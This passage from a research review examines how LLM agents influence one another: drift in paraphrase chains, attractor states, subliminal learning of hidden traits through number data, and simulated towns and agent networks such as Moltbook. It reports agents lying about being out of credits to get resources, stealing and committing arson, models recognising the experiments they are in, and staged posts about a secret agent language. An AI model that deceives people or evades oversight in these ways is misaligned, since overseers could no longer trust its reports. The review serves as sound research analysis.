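The chains also evened out how confident a text sounded. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a passage on artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain, and ran 100 chains from each. On a scale from 0 to 10, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended close to 4.4. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that as models repeatedly paraphrased medical texts, a growing share of versions sounded surer than the original, while the share that sounded less sure stayed roughly flat. The two results are compatible if the medical texts started out more cautious than the level models drift towards, which seems likely for medical writing.

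When Ghafouri and Ferrara put four arguments about a policy into one text and passed it from model to model, the types of argument that people find persuasive kept 25% of their content on average, while weaker types kept 14%. Which side an argument supported made no consistent difference. Most of the gap disappeared when each argument was passed on alone. If the same is true of tips, advice that sounds convincing will keep more of its content, whether or not it works.

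Ghafouri and Ferrara also gave the final texts to people, who found them more credible and polished than the originals but remembered fewer of the facts.

### Where the drift ends

An attractor is a state that texts drift towards from many starting points. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) measured attractors in chains of 50 steps, using six models and 20 texts written by people. In each chain, the task was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. Software scored every version for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

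For each model, task and property, they fitted a straight line to the scores:

final = I + s × initial

Here I and s are constants. If s is 0, every chain ends at the same value, whatever its starting text. If s is close to 1, texts mostly keep their differences. Applying the equation repeatedly leads to I/(1 − s), which is the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is 1 − s. For example, suppose I is 4 and s is 0.5 for reading difficulty. A text that starts at 16 falls to 12 after one chain and 10 after a second, and approaches 8 with further chains.

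Every combination had an attractor. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it, so the original text mattered less when models had more freedom. Attraction was also stronger for toxicity than for the other three properties, and toxicity quickly fell to almost nothing. The attractor's position depended on the model. For example, texts became shorter with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o mini.

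Comparing models after a single step could be misleading. When the task was to take inspiration from the text they received, Mistral 7B at first wrote less toxic texts than Llama 3 8B, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic.

These models are old, but Ghafouri and Ferrara found that a newer one drifts too. Agents on a forum mostly comment on posts and add to them, which is closer to continuing a text than to rephrasing it, so drift there is probably strong.

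Models also keep some kinds of content better than others. *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (Acerbi and Stubbersfield, 2023) tested ChatGPT on material from earlier studies of people and found the same biases those studies had found in people. In five experiments, one for each kind of content, ChatGPT favoured information that was negative, social, threatening, biologically counterintuitive or consistent with gender stereotypes.

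That can be consistent with the disappearance of toxicity in Perez and colleagues' chains, because Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which parts of the original remained, and a story can keep its threat while losing its angry language. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* also examined what retellers added, and 1,068 people rated the emotions in the retellings. The emotions stayed stable, but people invented more than ChatGPT did, and some retold the story from another character's point of view. In terms of cultural evolution, chains of people produced more variation for later retellers to choose from.

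### What drift does to an idea

An idea can therefore reach many agents but change along the way into what they would have said anyway. Liu cites a theory of learning in chains, which predicts that when each learner sees only what the previous one produced, the content moves towards what the learners already expected and away from the original evidence. The formula for contagion doesn't account for this change, because it measures how many agents hold an idea but not whether they all hold the same one.

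Drift also makes influence harder to recognize. The 1,000 sweetener chains had no contact with one another, yet their texts ended with almost the same degree of confidence, averaging 4.54 for those that had started out assertive and 4.29 for those that had started out hedged. If two agents on a forum take the same measured view of a subject, one may have persuaded the other, or both may have drifted to their model's usual position. An arbitrary detail, such as a library project in a city called Riverside with a budget of $4.7 million, is much better evidence of transmission, because no model would have come up with it without reading about it.

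Ideas drift only if agents reword them, and an agent that copies a skill file does not change the wording. Security researchers have shown that malicious instructions can copy themselves between connected agents.

### Two copies in conversation

Models can drift even when they have no text to retell. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic report on conversations between two instances of Claude Opus 4. In more than 90% of them, the instances explored philosophy, then thanked each other at length, and ended up exchanging symbols and a very small set of words. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor. One possible explanation, which Ko and Geiping take from Scott Alexander, is that each instance reflects the other's positive tendencies slightly more strongly, and the effect builds up over many turns.

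Other models do this too. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), a judge model sorted conversations into six phases, the last two being spiritual convergence and compression into symbols. DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3 235B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all reached these phases before the conversation was half over, and didn't leave them. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the researchers had given it the list of phases, so it may have found the pattern too readily. Still, models from four companies ended up in similar states without talking to one another, which looks like convergence.

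Ko and Geiping separated convergence from transmission in their own experiment. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics and converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its content and style. When a model debated a copy of itself, the replies moved to a region typical of that model, whatever the topic. The same happened when neither copy had to take a side. They used these debates as the control for debates between different models.

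When different models debated each other, the distance between their final replies was on average 23.6% smaller than if each had debated its own copy. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two-thirds of the way towards its partner's usual replies, while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved only about a quarter of the way. Claude's partners also picked up a minor habit from it, commenting on the conversation itself more than they did with their own copies.

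When copies of a model discussed a topic without assigned sides, their opinions settled at a level typical of that model instead of growing steadily more extreme. So if mutual amplification explains the talk of bliss, it doesn't apply to everything models discuss.

All of this happened within single conversations. Ko and Geiping didn't test whether Claude's partners would still comment on the conversation in a later session, and there is no reason to think they would without long-term memory.

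### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A model can also pick up a trait from data that has nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download. It works like this:

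1. A teacher model receives a prompt saying that it loves a certain animal, such as owls.
2. The teacher continues thousands of number sequences, and software discards any output that contains more than correctly formatted numbers.
3. The researchers train a student, which is a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of these outputs. The student never sees the prompt about owls.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and compare its answers with those of a control student. The control trained on numbers from a teacher that had no such prompt.

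With the model Qwen2.5 7B, most teachers' students named their teacher's favourite more often than the control student did. Teachers could also pass on a preference for a politician. In the most striking case, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of a teacher that favoured him did so in about 78%. A simple classifier could barely distinguish a teacher's number sequences from the control's, scoring 0.53 where guessing would score 0.5.

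The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. Even with Qwen, students of teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Chess moves transmitted preferences less well than numbers did.

A student model can pick up a teacher model's love of owls by training on numbers the teacher wrote. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues traced most of this effect to rare positions in the text where teachers with different traits would have written different things. When they left those positions out of training, the effect mostly disappeared. Cloud and colleagues' theory explains why it would matter whether the teacher and student started as the same model. Training a student to reproduce a teacher's output moves the student's weights in the teacher's direction. If the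 two started as the same model, this also moves the student towards the teacher's other traits.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different weights. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Qwen students named cats 1.2% of the time after training on numbers from a cat-loving OLMo model, compared with 2.0% before. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find some transfer between different models, after a very large number of runs. They worked mainly with small Pythia models, and counted a run as a success if the student favoured the target animal more than every control student did. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of runs succeeded, and in those runs the chance of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights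 and had seen their training data in a different order, 19% succeeded, with a typical rise of 0.8 points. Transfer is therefore possible without a shared base model, but it is usually tiny. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also found much weaker transfer across models.

The effect can be fragile even within one model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied how it depends on LoRA, a training method that adds a small set of new weights and leaves the originals unchanged. One Qwen student, trained with Qwen's standard prompt, named wolves in 50% of its answers when that prompt was present and in 13% with no prompt, close to the untrained model's 9%. The effect also vanished when Nief and colleagues trained all of the model's weights. Tang and colleagues dispute that limit because they obtained transfer in a small Pythia model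 by training all of its weights.

A hidden trait, like anything learned in training, takes effect more slowly than a post an agent reads, but lasts longer. It is also much harder to detect, because it doesn't depend on what the text means. A moderator can read a post and delete it, but nobody could have worked out from those number sequences which politician the student would come to prefer.

It is unclear whether a model trained on an agent forum would pick up hidden traits in this way. It might well share a base model with the forum's agents, since so many agents run on the same one. But in the experiments every example came from a teacher with a single strong preference, while a forum's posts come from agents with many different prompts, whose quirks would probably dilute one another. A new copy of their model would already have any trait they all get from it. However, posts are prose,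 which can carry more than numbers can. Tang and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which preferences passed between different families of models through ordinary text that researchers had filtered.

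## Simulated towns and societies

In the games and chains, each agent had one small task, such as naming a letter or rewriting a note. Agents in a simulated town can walk about, choose whom to talk to, remember the conversation the next day and change their plans because of it. This makes a town closer to the networks Tabarrok and Clark had in mind, but its results are harder to interpret because researchers design the town, its residents and often the residents' goals.

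### Two pieces of news in Smallville

The best-known early town is Smallville, which Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) built for *Generative Agents*. Its 25 residents ran on GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date. Each began with a paragraph about its job, character and the people it knew, then planned its days, moved around a map and talked to agents it met.

An agent's whole history would not fit in the model's context window, so the program kept everything the agent saw or did in a list called the memory stream. Whenever the agent had to act or reply, the program scored each memory in three ways:

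- **Recency.** The score falls by 0.5% for each hour of game time since the agent last retrieved the memory.
- **Importance.** The model rates each new memory from 1 to 10. It gave 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking a crush on a date.
- **Relevance.** The program converts the memory and the current situation into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures how similar the lists are.

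The program rescaled each score to run from 0 to 1, added the three together and put the highest-scoring memories into the prompt. In an invented example, when a friend mentions parties, yesterday's invitation might score 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.9 = 2.2, while this morning's breakfast scores 1.0 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2. The program measured recency from the last time a memory was retrieved, so news that kept coming up stayed easy to recall.

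The agents also drew conclusions from their memories, a process Park and colleagues call reflection. An agent reflected whenever the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. The model took the latest 100 memories, generated three questions about them, retrieved memories relevant to each question, and wrote down its inferences. The agent stored these in its memory stream, so later reflections could build on them.

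The researchers tested whether information would spread by giving one agent, Sam, a plan to run for mayor and another, Isabella, a plan to hold a Valentine's Day party. No other agent knew of either plan at first. When all 25 agents were asked about both after two days of game time, eight (32%) knew about the candidacy and 13 (52%) knew about the party. Because language models often claim knowledge they don't have, the researchers searched each agent's memory for the conversation in which it had heard the news, and they found one for every agent that claimed to know.

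That check makes this one of the clearest demonstrations of transmission, since no agent could have worked out alone that Isabella was planning a party. Only five of the 12 agents who were invited came. Three of the others said they were busy, and four said they were interested but never added the party to their plans. One agent, Tom, remembered that he was meant to discuss the election with Isabella at the party, but wasn't sure that there was a party.

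The researchers did not run a comparison town without memory, so the study doesn't show how much memory helps news spread. They switched off parts of the memory system only while agents answered interview questions at the end. When they did, 100 human judges found the answers less believable, which shows that memory makes agents more convincing.

News may also spread unusually easily among agents of this kind. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (Bian, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated group chats on eight models with human ones. The simulated chats were more positive and more repetitive, and topics raised in the first seven turns had more influence on the rest of the conversation. Park and colleagues noticed something similar in Smallville. Isabella rarely turned down other agents' ideas for the party, such as a Shakespeare reading, and later said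 she was very interested in literature.

### Jobs, taxes and a planted religion

In 2024 the company Altera applied the idea in the video game Minecraft. *Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024) describes agents with separate modules for memory, goals, social awareness and other functions. The researchers could remove a module and see what stopped working.

In one experiment, 30 agents with identical personalities spent 20 minutes in a village, with the shared goal of surviving and making the village efficient. Nobody gave them jobs. Every five to ten seconds, each agent set itself a smaller goal, and GPT-4o later used these goals to label the agents with roles such as farmer, miner, guard and blacksmith. Agents mostly kept to one role, and their actions fitted it. For example, farmers gathered seeds and guards made fences. When the researchers removed the social module, which let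 agents form a picture of what the others were doing, the roles became more alike and no longer lasted.

The agents responded to one another by taking on different jobs instead of similar ones. This division of labour came partly from the prompt, which told each agent to find a subgoal that served the community's goal and listed what everyone else was doing. The shared goal also influenced which jobs appeared. Scouts and strategists appeared only when the researchers asked for a military society, and curators and collectors only when they asked for an artistic village.

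In a second experiment, 25 agents lived under a constitution that told them to put 20% of their possessions in a community chest at each tax season. On average they paid that much, even without police. Three other agents campaigned for or against taxes. Halfway through, an election-manager agent turned the residents' comments into amendments, the residents voted, and everyone received the new constitution. In one run with anti-tax campaigners, the tax rate fell to between 5% and 10%, and average payments fell from 20% to 9%. Pro-tax campaigners had the opposite effect.

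The most informative runs kept the constitution fixed. Campaigners still campaigned and agents still gave their views, but payments stayed the same. Persuasion therefore affected payments only by changing the written rule. This looks more like following an instruction than holding a norm, because a norm about fair taxes should have weakened as opinion turned against it. When the researchers removed the social, goal and grounding modules, payments rose after the vote whichever side had campaigned.

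The third experiment was a single run with 500 agents, spread over six towns and the countryside between them. Twenty were priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion that worships a Flying Spaghetti Monster, and their prompts made them eager to convert others. Ahn and colleagues counted an agent as a direct convert once it said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert once it said "pasta" or "spaghetti". Both groups were still growing after two hours.

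Counting converts by the words they use is a poor measure of belief. An agent that told a priest it didn't believe in the Spaghetti Monster would count as a direct convert, and one that mentioned pasta while planning dinner could count as an indirect one. Agents also stayed in the count once they were added, so the total could never fall. The experiment is better evidence that vocabulary spreads, since few agents would have mentioned the Spaghetti Monster without hearing about it. By Scott Alexander's test of real effects, a conversion would also have to change what the agent did, which the researchers didn't measure.

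Ahn and colleagues also tracked topics that nobody had planted. Agents in one town often discussed the environment, while pranks were popular in another. The researchers conclude that a different culture spread in each town. But each town had only about 33 residents with randomly generated personalities, so some of the differences may have been there from the start.

### Five towns on different models

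Each run of Smallville and Project Sid used models from a single company. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), from the start-up Emergence AI, compared five towns of ten agents each. The towns differed only in the models their agents ran on. Each agent had a record of events, a diary and a list of its relationships. Agents lost energy over time and died if they ran out. They could propose laws, which needed 70% of the vote, and vote to remove one another. Their instructions prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception, but the program let them steal, punch and set fire to buildings.

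The results below cover 15 days. The crime totals come from a company post with the same title, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*.

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 |
| All four models mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |

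The Grok agents all died within about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents rarely harmed one another, but they failed to do what they needed to survive and died within seven days.

Angelo (2026) reported the results in Fortune under a headline that called Claude the safest. Akkil and colleagues say their study doesn't rank models, because the figures come from one run per town and they chose each company's cheaper models. The order also depends on the measure used, since the Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed lies. In 18 cases, an agent announced that it had no credits left and would shut down unless someone sent it one, when it still had credits according to the ledger.

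The constitutions don't show that agents formed norms either. Akkil and colleagues counted new articles but didn't measure whether anyone obeyed them, and 98% of votes in the Claude town were in favour. The team ran each town several times, and its general character stayed the same. That makes the results more reliable, but it also suggests that the character came from the model. Under Anagnou and Salge's third test, if a pattern is a norm, groups in similar conditions should settle on different ones.

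The mixed town is better suited to showing influence, because the same models also lived in towns without other models. Emergence AI writes that Claude agents, peaceful by themselves, took up intimidation and theft in the mixed town and may have learned this from others. The paper's numbers support this only weakly, since the two Claude agents committed three violations in 8,168 actions, all by an agent called Kade. According to *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, a Claude agent twice stole credits from the arsonist who had burned its home and the library. These thefts sound more like retaliation than a learned habit.

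Grok agents changed more, with violations making up 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues attribute the difference to calmer neighbours. This explanation is plausible, but the lower figure comes from three agents in a single run, and one of them committed nine of the ten violations.

The mixed town also came closest to enforcing a norm. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations that the paper attributes to particular agents (the company's post gives a higher total, 352). Huxiu reports that the residents voted four to one to expel both, with Mira casting the deciding vote against herself. The researchers supplied the prohibitions and the voting procedure, but the residents decided to use them and chose whom to use them against. Crime later levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed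 some restraint, but according to the company's post, crime levelled off when seven of the ten agents had died.

Agents could also give their town new abilities by writing software tools and getting them approved. Across all five towns, they added two tools, using one six times and the other three times.

### How far small changes alter the outcome

Each of these towns depends on hundreds of choices about wording, memory and layout. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the University of Southern California argue that no conclusion should be stronger than the tests showing that it holds under other reasonable choices. A robustness audit reruns a simulation, changing one such choice at a time. Some changes alter the design, such as how much agents remember. Others only present the same information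 differently, for example as a list instead of a paragraph. The researchers would require little testing for a study that only suggests a hypothesis, more for one that explains why something happened, and the most for one that guides policy.

Their follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), found that presentation alone can have a very large effect on cooperation. Two agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, each given a short persona description telling it to be strategic and maximize its payoff. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time when the description was a plain paragraph and 23.0% of the time when the same content was a descriptive list. The largest difference between layouts was 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for DeepSeek V3.2.

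The change of layout affected three of the four models more when they played copies of themselves than when they played simple scripted opponents. It moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average against the scripted opponents and by 75 against a copy. A likely reason is that one defection provokes another. But the effect on DeepSeek was slightly smaller when it played a copy, so it isn't safe to assume that interaction always magnifies small differences.

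The way the program wrote out an agent's memories mattered less, and significantly changed cooperation only for GPT-5.2, by 6 points. The amount of memory mattered more in a simulated social network of 100 agents. For three of the four models, it changed how much agents kept to others with similar views.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, gives a better idea of how common such effects are, using 9,115 runs of twelve open-weight models in five kinds of game. All the models are small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Changes in presentation affected the outcome in 8 of 71 comparisons, compared with 56 of 111 for changes in design. It is hard to know in advance which changes in presentation will matter. Swapping the order of two listed actions lowered one model's cooperation by 58 points, and putting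 the persona in a table stopped another from forming conventions.

Bin Tareaf rates only one finding as robust, that agents form shared conventions, and even that needed a correction. The agents had all seen the possible names in the same order. When each agent saw them in its own random order, seven of eight models still reached agreement, but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long. The agents had apparently been agreeing partly because they favoured the same positions in the list. Ashery and colleagues had avoided this problem by shuffling their list of letters.

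Neither team audited a town. Repeating a town many times is expensive: simulating two days in Smallville took several days and cost thousands of dollars. Emergence AI repeated its runs but varied only the models. The towns' results could therefore be more fragile than they look, though nobody knows by how much.

### Models that guess the purpose of a study

An agent may also behave as expected because it recognizes the experiment, a possibility also raised in the dispute over data leakage in the naming game. The Huxiu article on a village of agents serving real people mentions a review of 576 simulations in which models often guessed what the researchers were testing. Huxiu doesn't name the review, but the figures match those in the September 2026 version of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025).

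Reviewers checked 576 simulations from 350 papers against six requirements, and only 14 met them all. Agents should have varied profiles, interact directly and keep memories. Researchers should not steer them towards the result, the agents should not recognize the experiment, and claims about people should rest on real human data.

To test recognition, the reviewers showed each simulation's instructions to six recent models and asked what the study was for. The models were right 65.2% of the time. This rate is high, but a model that can name an experiment when asked may not think of it while taking part, and these models are newer than the ones many of the studies used. Older models were right 50.8% of the time on a pilot set of 39 papers, and the reviewers conclude that the problem grows as models improve. The comparison is only suggestive because the two sets of papers differ.

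The same six models classified 50.6% of the prompts as steering agents more than necessary. This figure is less certain, because GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 72% of the prompts and Gemini 3.7 Flash only 27%. Agreement with human judges was moderate at best, partly because the models tended to count a personality description as steering.

Models guessed the purpose of open-ended societies, the category closest to the towns, only 25% of the time, probably because a town isn't based on a single famous experiment. But they judged that 56% of the prompts steered the agents, which is a different weakness from that of most simulations. Both figures are rough because the category has only ten studies.

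The reviewers then reran five published experiments with the problems removed:

- **False news.** The original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias. Without that line, the share believing a false story fell from 56% to 33%.
- **Friends and enemies.** According to a theory in social psychology, groups of three tend towards balanced patterns, such as two friends with a common enemy. When agents could see everyone's relationships, 61% of groups were balanced. When they had to infer them from conversation, 34% were.
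- **The telephone game.** The original prompt asked agents to pass on a message as accurately as possible. Without this request, its meaning drifted faster.
- **Following the crowd.** Agents changed their answers less often when they heard others' views in a discussion than when they read how many had chosen each answer.
- **Popularity.** Some agents ended up with many more friends than others, as in the original, even when newcomers could no longer see how many friends each agent had.

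According to the review's abstract, group effects often "vanish or reverse" when studies follow its principles. In these reruns, most of the effects shrank, and the popularity effect survived. The crowd experiment replaced an unrealistic count with a discussion, which also gave agents less precise information. The lack of realism is a fair objection to a study of people, who seldom see such a count, but it matters less for a study of agents, because many forums show them vote totals.

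### What was in the prompts

| Result | What the researchers supplied | What the agents did with it |
|---|---|---|
| News of Isabella's party | Isabella's plan to hold it | Told one another, in conversations that the researchers traced |
| Jobs in the Minecraft village | A shared goal and a list of what others were doing | Divided up the work |
| Changes in tax | The tax, the vote and the campaigners | Shifted their views, then obeyed the new rule |
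| Spread of Pastafarianism | The religion and 20 eager priests | Repeated its vocabulary |
| Order and crime in the five towns | The prohibitions, the forbidden actions and the vote | Obeyed, broke or enforced the rules, largely according to model |

The spread of news is the most reliable of these results. It doesn't depend on agents resembling people, and even an agent that had guessed the study's purpose would have needed someone to tell it about the party. The exact shares, 32% and 52%, are much less reliable because they would probably change with the model and the map's layout.

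The evidence for division of labour is also fairly strong, because the division disappeared when agents could no longer see one another, but no one has tested it with a prompt that doesn't ask for subgoals. The tax experiment shows that agents can persuade one another to change a rule within a procedure that researchers designed for that purpose.

The evidence for norms is weaker. The most important rules were already in the prompts, and nobody checked whether the articles that agents added to the constitutions mattered. The expulsion of Flora and Mira shows that agents will sometimes punish others for breaking a rule they were given. Researchers could test whether agents would make such a rule themselves by leaving the ban on theft out of the instructions and seeing whether agents that had been robbed came to forbid it.

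## Agent-only social networks: who is acting, and do members change one another?

In a simulated town, researchers write the rules and know who controls each resident. On a public network for agents, thousands of owners send agents for their own reasons, so no researcher has designed the society. The drawback is that outsiders see only posts, comments and votes. They can't see an agent's memory file, and they often can't tell whether the agent or its owner decided what to write.

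### Moltbook, OpenClaw and Chirper.ai

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 with a design copied from Reddit's. Agents post in topic communities called submolts, and comment and vote on one another's posts. An agent's karma is its running total of approval. People can read everything, but under the rules they may post only through an agent.

Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, which stores each agent's personality, working rules and memory in text files that the owner can edit. A timer called the heartbeat wakes the agent at intervals. Moltbook's skill file sets a minimum of four hours between visits. On each visit the agent reads the feed and decides whether to post, comment or do nothing. The skill file also includes suggested topics, such as something the agent "helped your human with today".

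How much an agent remembers of a visit depends on its setup. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 visits each. Each agent kept one session going across visits, and OpenClaw replaced the older part with a summary when the context window filled up. A post the agent read in the morning might still be in its window that afternoon, whereas an agent that starts a new session for each visit would have only its files.

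Wilson and colleagues mainly studied how far an owner can steer an agent without dictating its posts. Four of their agents ran on the same model with different personality files. The tersest averaged 9 words per post or comment and the wordiest 261. When they kept the default personality and changed the model, the averages ranged only from 92 to 216. Each setting had only one agent, so the smaller differences could be due to chance, but a 28-fold gap is hard to explain by chance. Owners can also tell an agent exactly what to post, or use its access key to post under its name.

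Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026. Sobhan (2026), in *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents*, reported that the site's founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, would join Meta Superintelligence Labs. Activity has fallen far since the launch. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted about 124,000 active agents in the busiest week and less than a tenth of that later. By 6 October, about 185,000 agents had posted or commented, some 12% of the 1.5 million accounts Moltbook had reported. Agents were still writing roughly 10,000 posts a day, but only a few tens of new agents were joining in each day. Most of the research on Moltbook covers its first weeks, when nearly all the agents were new.

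Chirper.ai is an older network on which only AI agents post. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) report that it had about 65,000 agents over several months, running on preset models. They list its agents as having no memory of their own, unlike Moltbook's. Their standard must be strict, because they list Smallville's agents the same way, and those agents had the memory stream. Chirper.ai is a natural comparison with Moltbook for studying what memory adds, although the two networks also differ in their models.

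On either network, researchers have to separate influence from homophily, the tendency of similar members to seek one another out. If two agents both write about chess, one may have influenced the other, or they may have met because both already wrote about it.

### Who decided to post

Moltbook's early security was so poor that the name on a post is weak evidence of who wrote it. Ning Li (2026) recounts in *The Moltbook Illusion* that the security company Wiz found the site's database unprotected, and that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents. The news site 404 Media found that the unprotected database let outsiders post as any agent. According to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, people exploited such weaknesses to stage some of the most viral moments, including a post in which an agent seemed to rally others to invent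 a secret language.

Ning Li tried to distinguish autonomous posting from human prompting by its timing. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while a person may tell an agent to post at any moment. For each agent, Li calculated the coefficient of variation, or CoV, of the time between posts:

CoV = standard deviation of the intervals ÷ mean interval

Li counted agents with a coefficient of variation (CoV) below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. In an invented example, intervals of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours give a CoV of about 0.2, while intervals of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours have the same mean but a CoV of about 1.4.

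The data covered 55,932 agents over two weeks, but only 9,838 had made the five posts the method needs. The method classified 15.3% of these as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between.

Li then looked for the first post on each of six themes that had made headlines. The first posts about consciousness, a crustacean religion and a cryptocurrency came from agents with irregular timing. The first anti-human manifesto came from an agent in the middle range, but such posts became one-seventh as common after the site went offline for 44 hours and owners had to reconnect their agents. Li takes this drop as a sign that people had been involved in the earlier ones. The phrase "my human" came from Moltbook's skill file. The evidence on the sixth theme, a secret language, was mixed. Li concludes that none of the six began with a clearly autonomous agent.

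That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because Li could classify the timing of only four of the six first posters. Just 15.3% of classified agents count as autonomous, so four picked at random would include no autonomous agents about half the time. The secret language also casts doubt on the method, since timing gave no clear answer there even though people are now known to have staged the best-known post.

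The cut-offs can misplace agents too. An agent that wakes every four hours and, with no human involved, posts on a random fraction p of its visits has a CoV of √(1 − p). It scores below 0.5 only if it posts on more than three-quarters of its visits. If it posts on one visit in five, it scores 0.89, which is in the middle range, and an owner who turns the computer off at night could raise the score further. Regular timing doesn't prove autonomy either, because an owner can prompt an agent on a schedule, as Li acknowledges.

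Li mainly uses the shutdown to check the method. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. But every agent needed its owner to reconnect it, so the first to return would be those with attentive owners, whether or not the owners had been writing the posts. Li's account of the restart is also inconsistent. Li dates it to 3 February, but a 44-hour shutdown starting at 17:35 on 31 January would have ended on 2 February, when Li, Li and Zhou recorded almost 20,000 active agents. Li also writes in one passage that the human-run agents returned first, and in another that the heartbeat-driven ones did.

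There is better evidence that single owners ran large groups of accounts. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Li's initial sample, nearly all of them on 5 February. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found signs of coordination, such as numbered names or duplicate posts, in 13.7% of agents. In the largest operation, agents with 136 different names posted the same cryptocurrency message 2,411 times.

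Vote counts are unreliable too. Three of Li's four accounts also wrote three of the four highest-scoring posts in Zhang and colleagues' data. These posts scored between 586,000 and 731,000 points each, although the data contained only 27,269 agents. Another agent had published working code that exploited a fault in the voting system by sending 50 votes at once.

For most individual posts, nobody can tell whether an agent or a person chose the words. Zhang and colleagues also report that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, which suggests that people were involved in much of it, even if they only had their computers on. This uncertainty affects any study of whether members change one another. If an owner dictates every post, an account that never changes reflects the owner's resistance to influence rather than the agent's.

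### Many replies, few conversations

Zhang and colleagues searched nine days of early Moltbook posts and comments for keywords and counted about 100,000 mentions of governance and 20,000 of religion. Agents had also set up 50 communities devoted to religion. Zhang and colleagues describe these as institutions that agents developed spontaneously within three to five days. But keyword counts can't show that any agent obeyed a rule or kept a faith. Many communities were also short-lived, with 47.3% going quiet within an hour of their creation.

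The pattern of replies looked much less like a society, because few pairs of agents were reciprocal, meaning that each had commented on the other. Zhang and colleagues found that 4.1% of interacting pairs were reciprocal. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, found 2.9% in a larger dataset of 148,000 agents over the first month, and Ning Li found 1.1%, compared with 20% to 30% in typical human networks. The studies calculate the figure differently, but all three results are far below the human range.

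Conversations were also shallow. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 88.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) puts the figure for Reddit at roughly 60%. It also reports that the typical Moltbook post received its first comment after 34 seconds. A single agent with a four-hour heartbeat would usually take far longer to respond, but with thousands of agents, some are always active.

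De Marzo, Marin and Garcia examined eight months of data and found that only 13% of discussions with at least 25 comments were completely flat. In the typical discussion of that size, the longest chain of replies was three levels deep. Much larger discussions were hardly any deeper, and discussions got wider as more agents joined.

Zhang and colleagues ranked agents by how much they talked about consciousness and autonomy. The top quarter had 38% fewer conversation partners than the quarter just below it.

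The site's design probably explains some of the low reciprocity. Ning Li found that 85.9% of first contacts between two agents happened when one commented on a new post with few votes. An agent that only reads the latest posts each time it runs will rarely meet the same agent twice, even if its model readily engages with others. So low reciprocity is good evidence that few agents formed relationships, but not that they ignored what they read, since an agent can pick up an idea from a post without replying to it.

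### Did agents change after taking part?

Li, Li and Zhou tested for influence more directly. They defined socialization as change in an agent's behaviour that comes from sustained interaction rather than from its own drift or outside events. Their data covered about 290,000 posts by 39,000 agents, from the launch to 8 February. They used software to measure how similar any two posts were in meaning.

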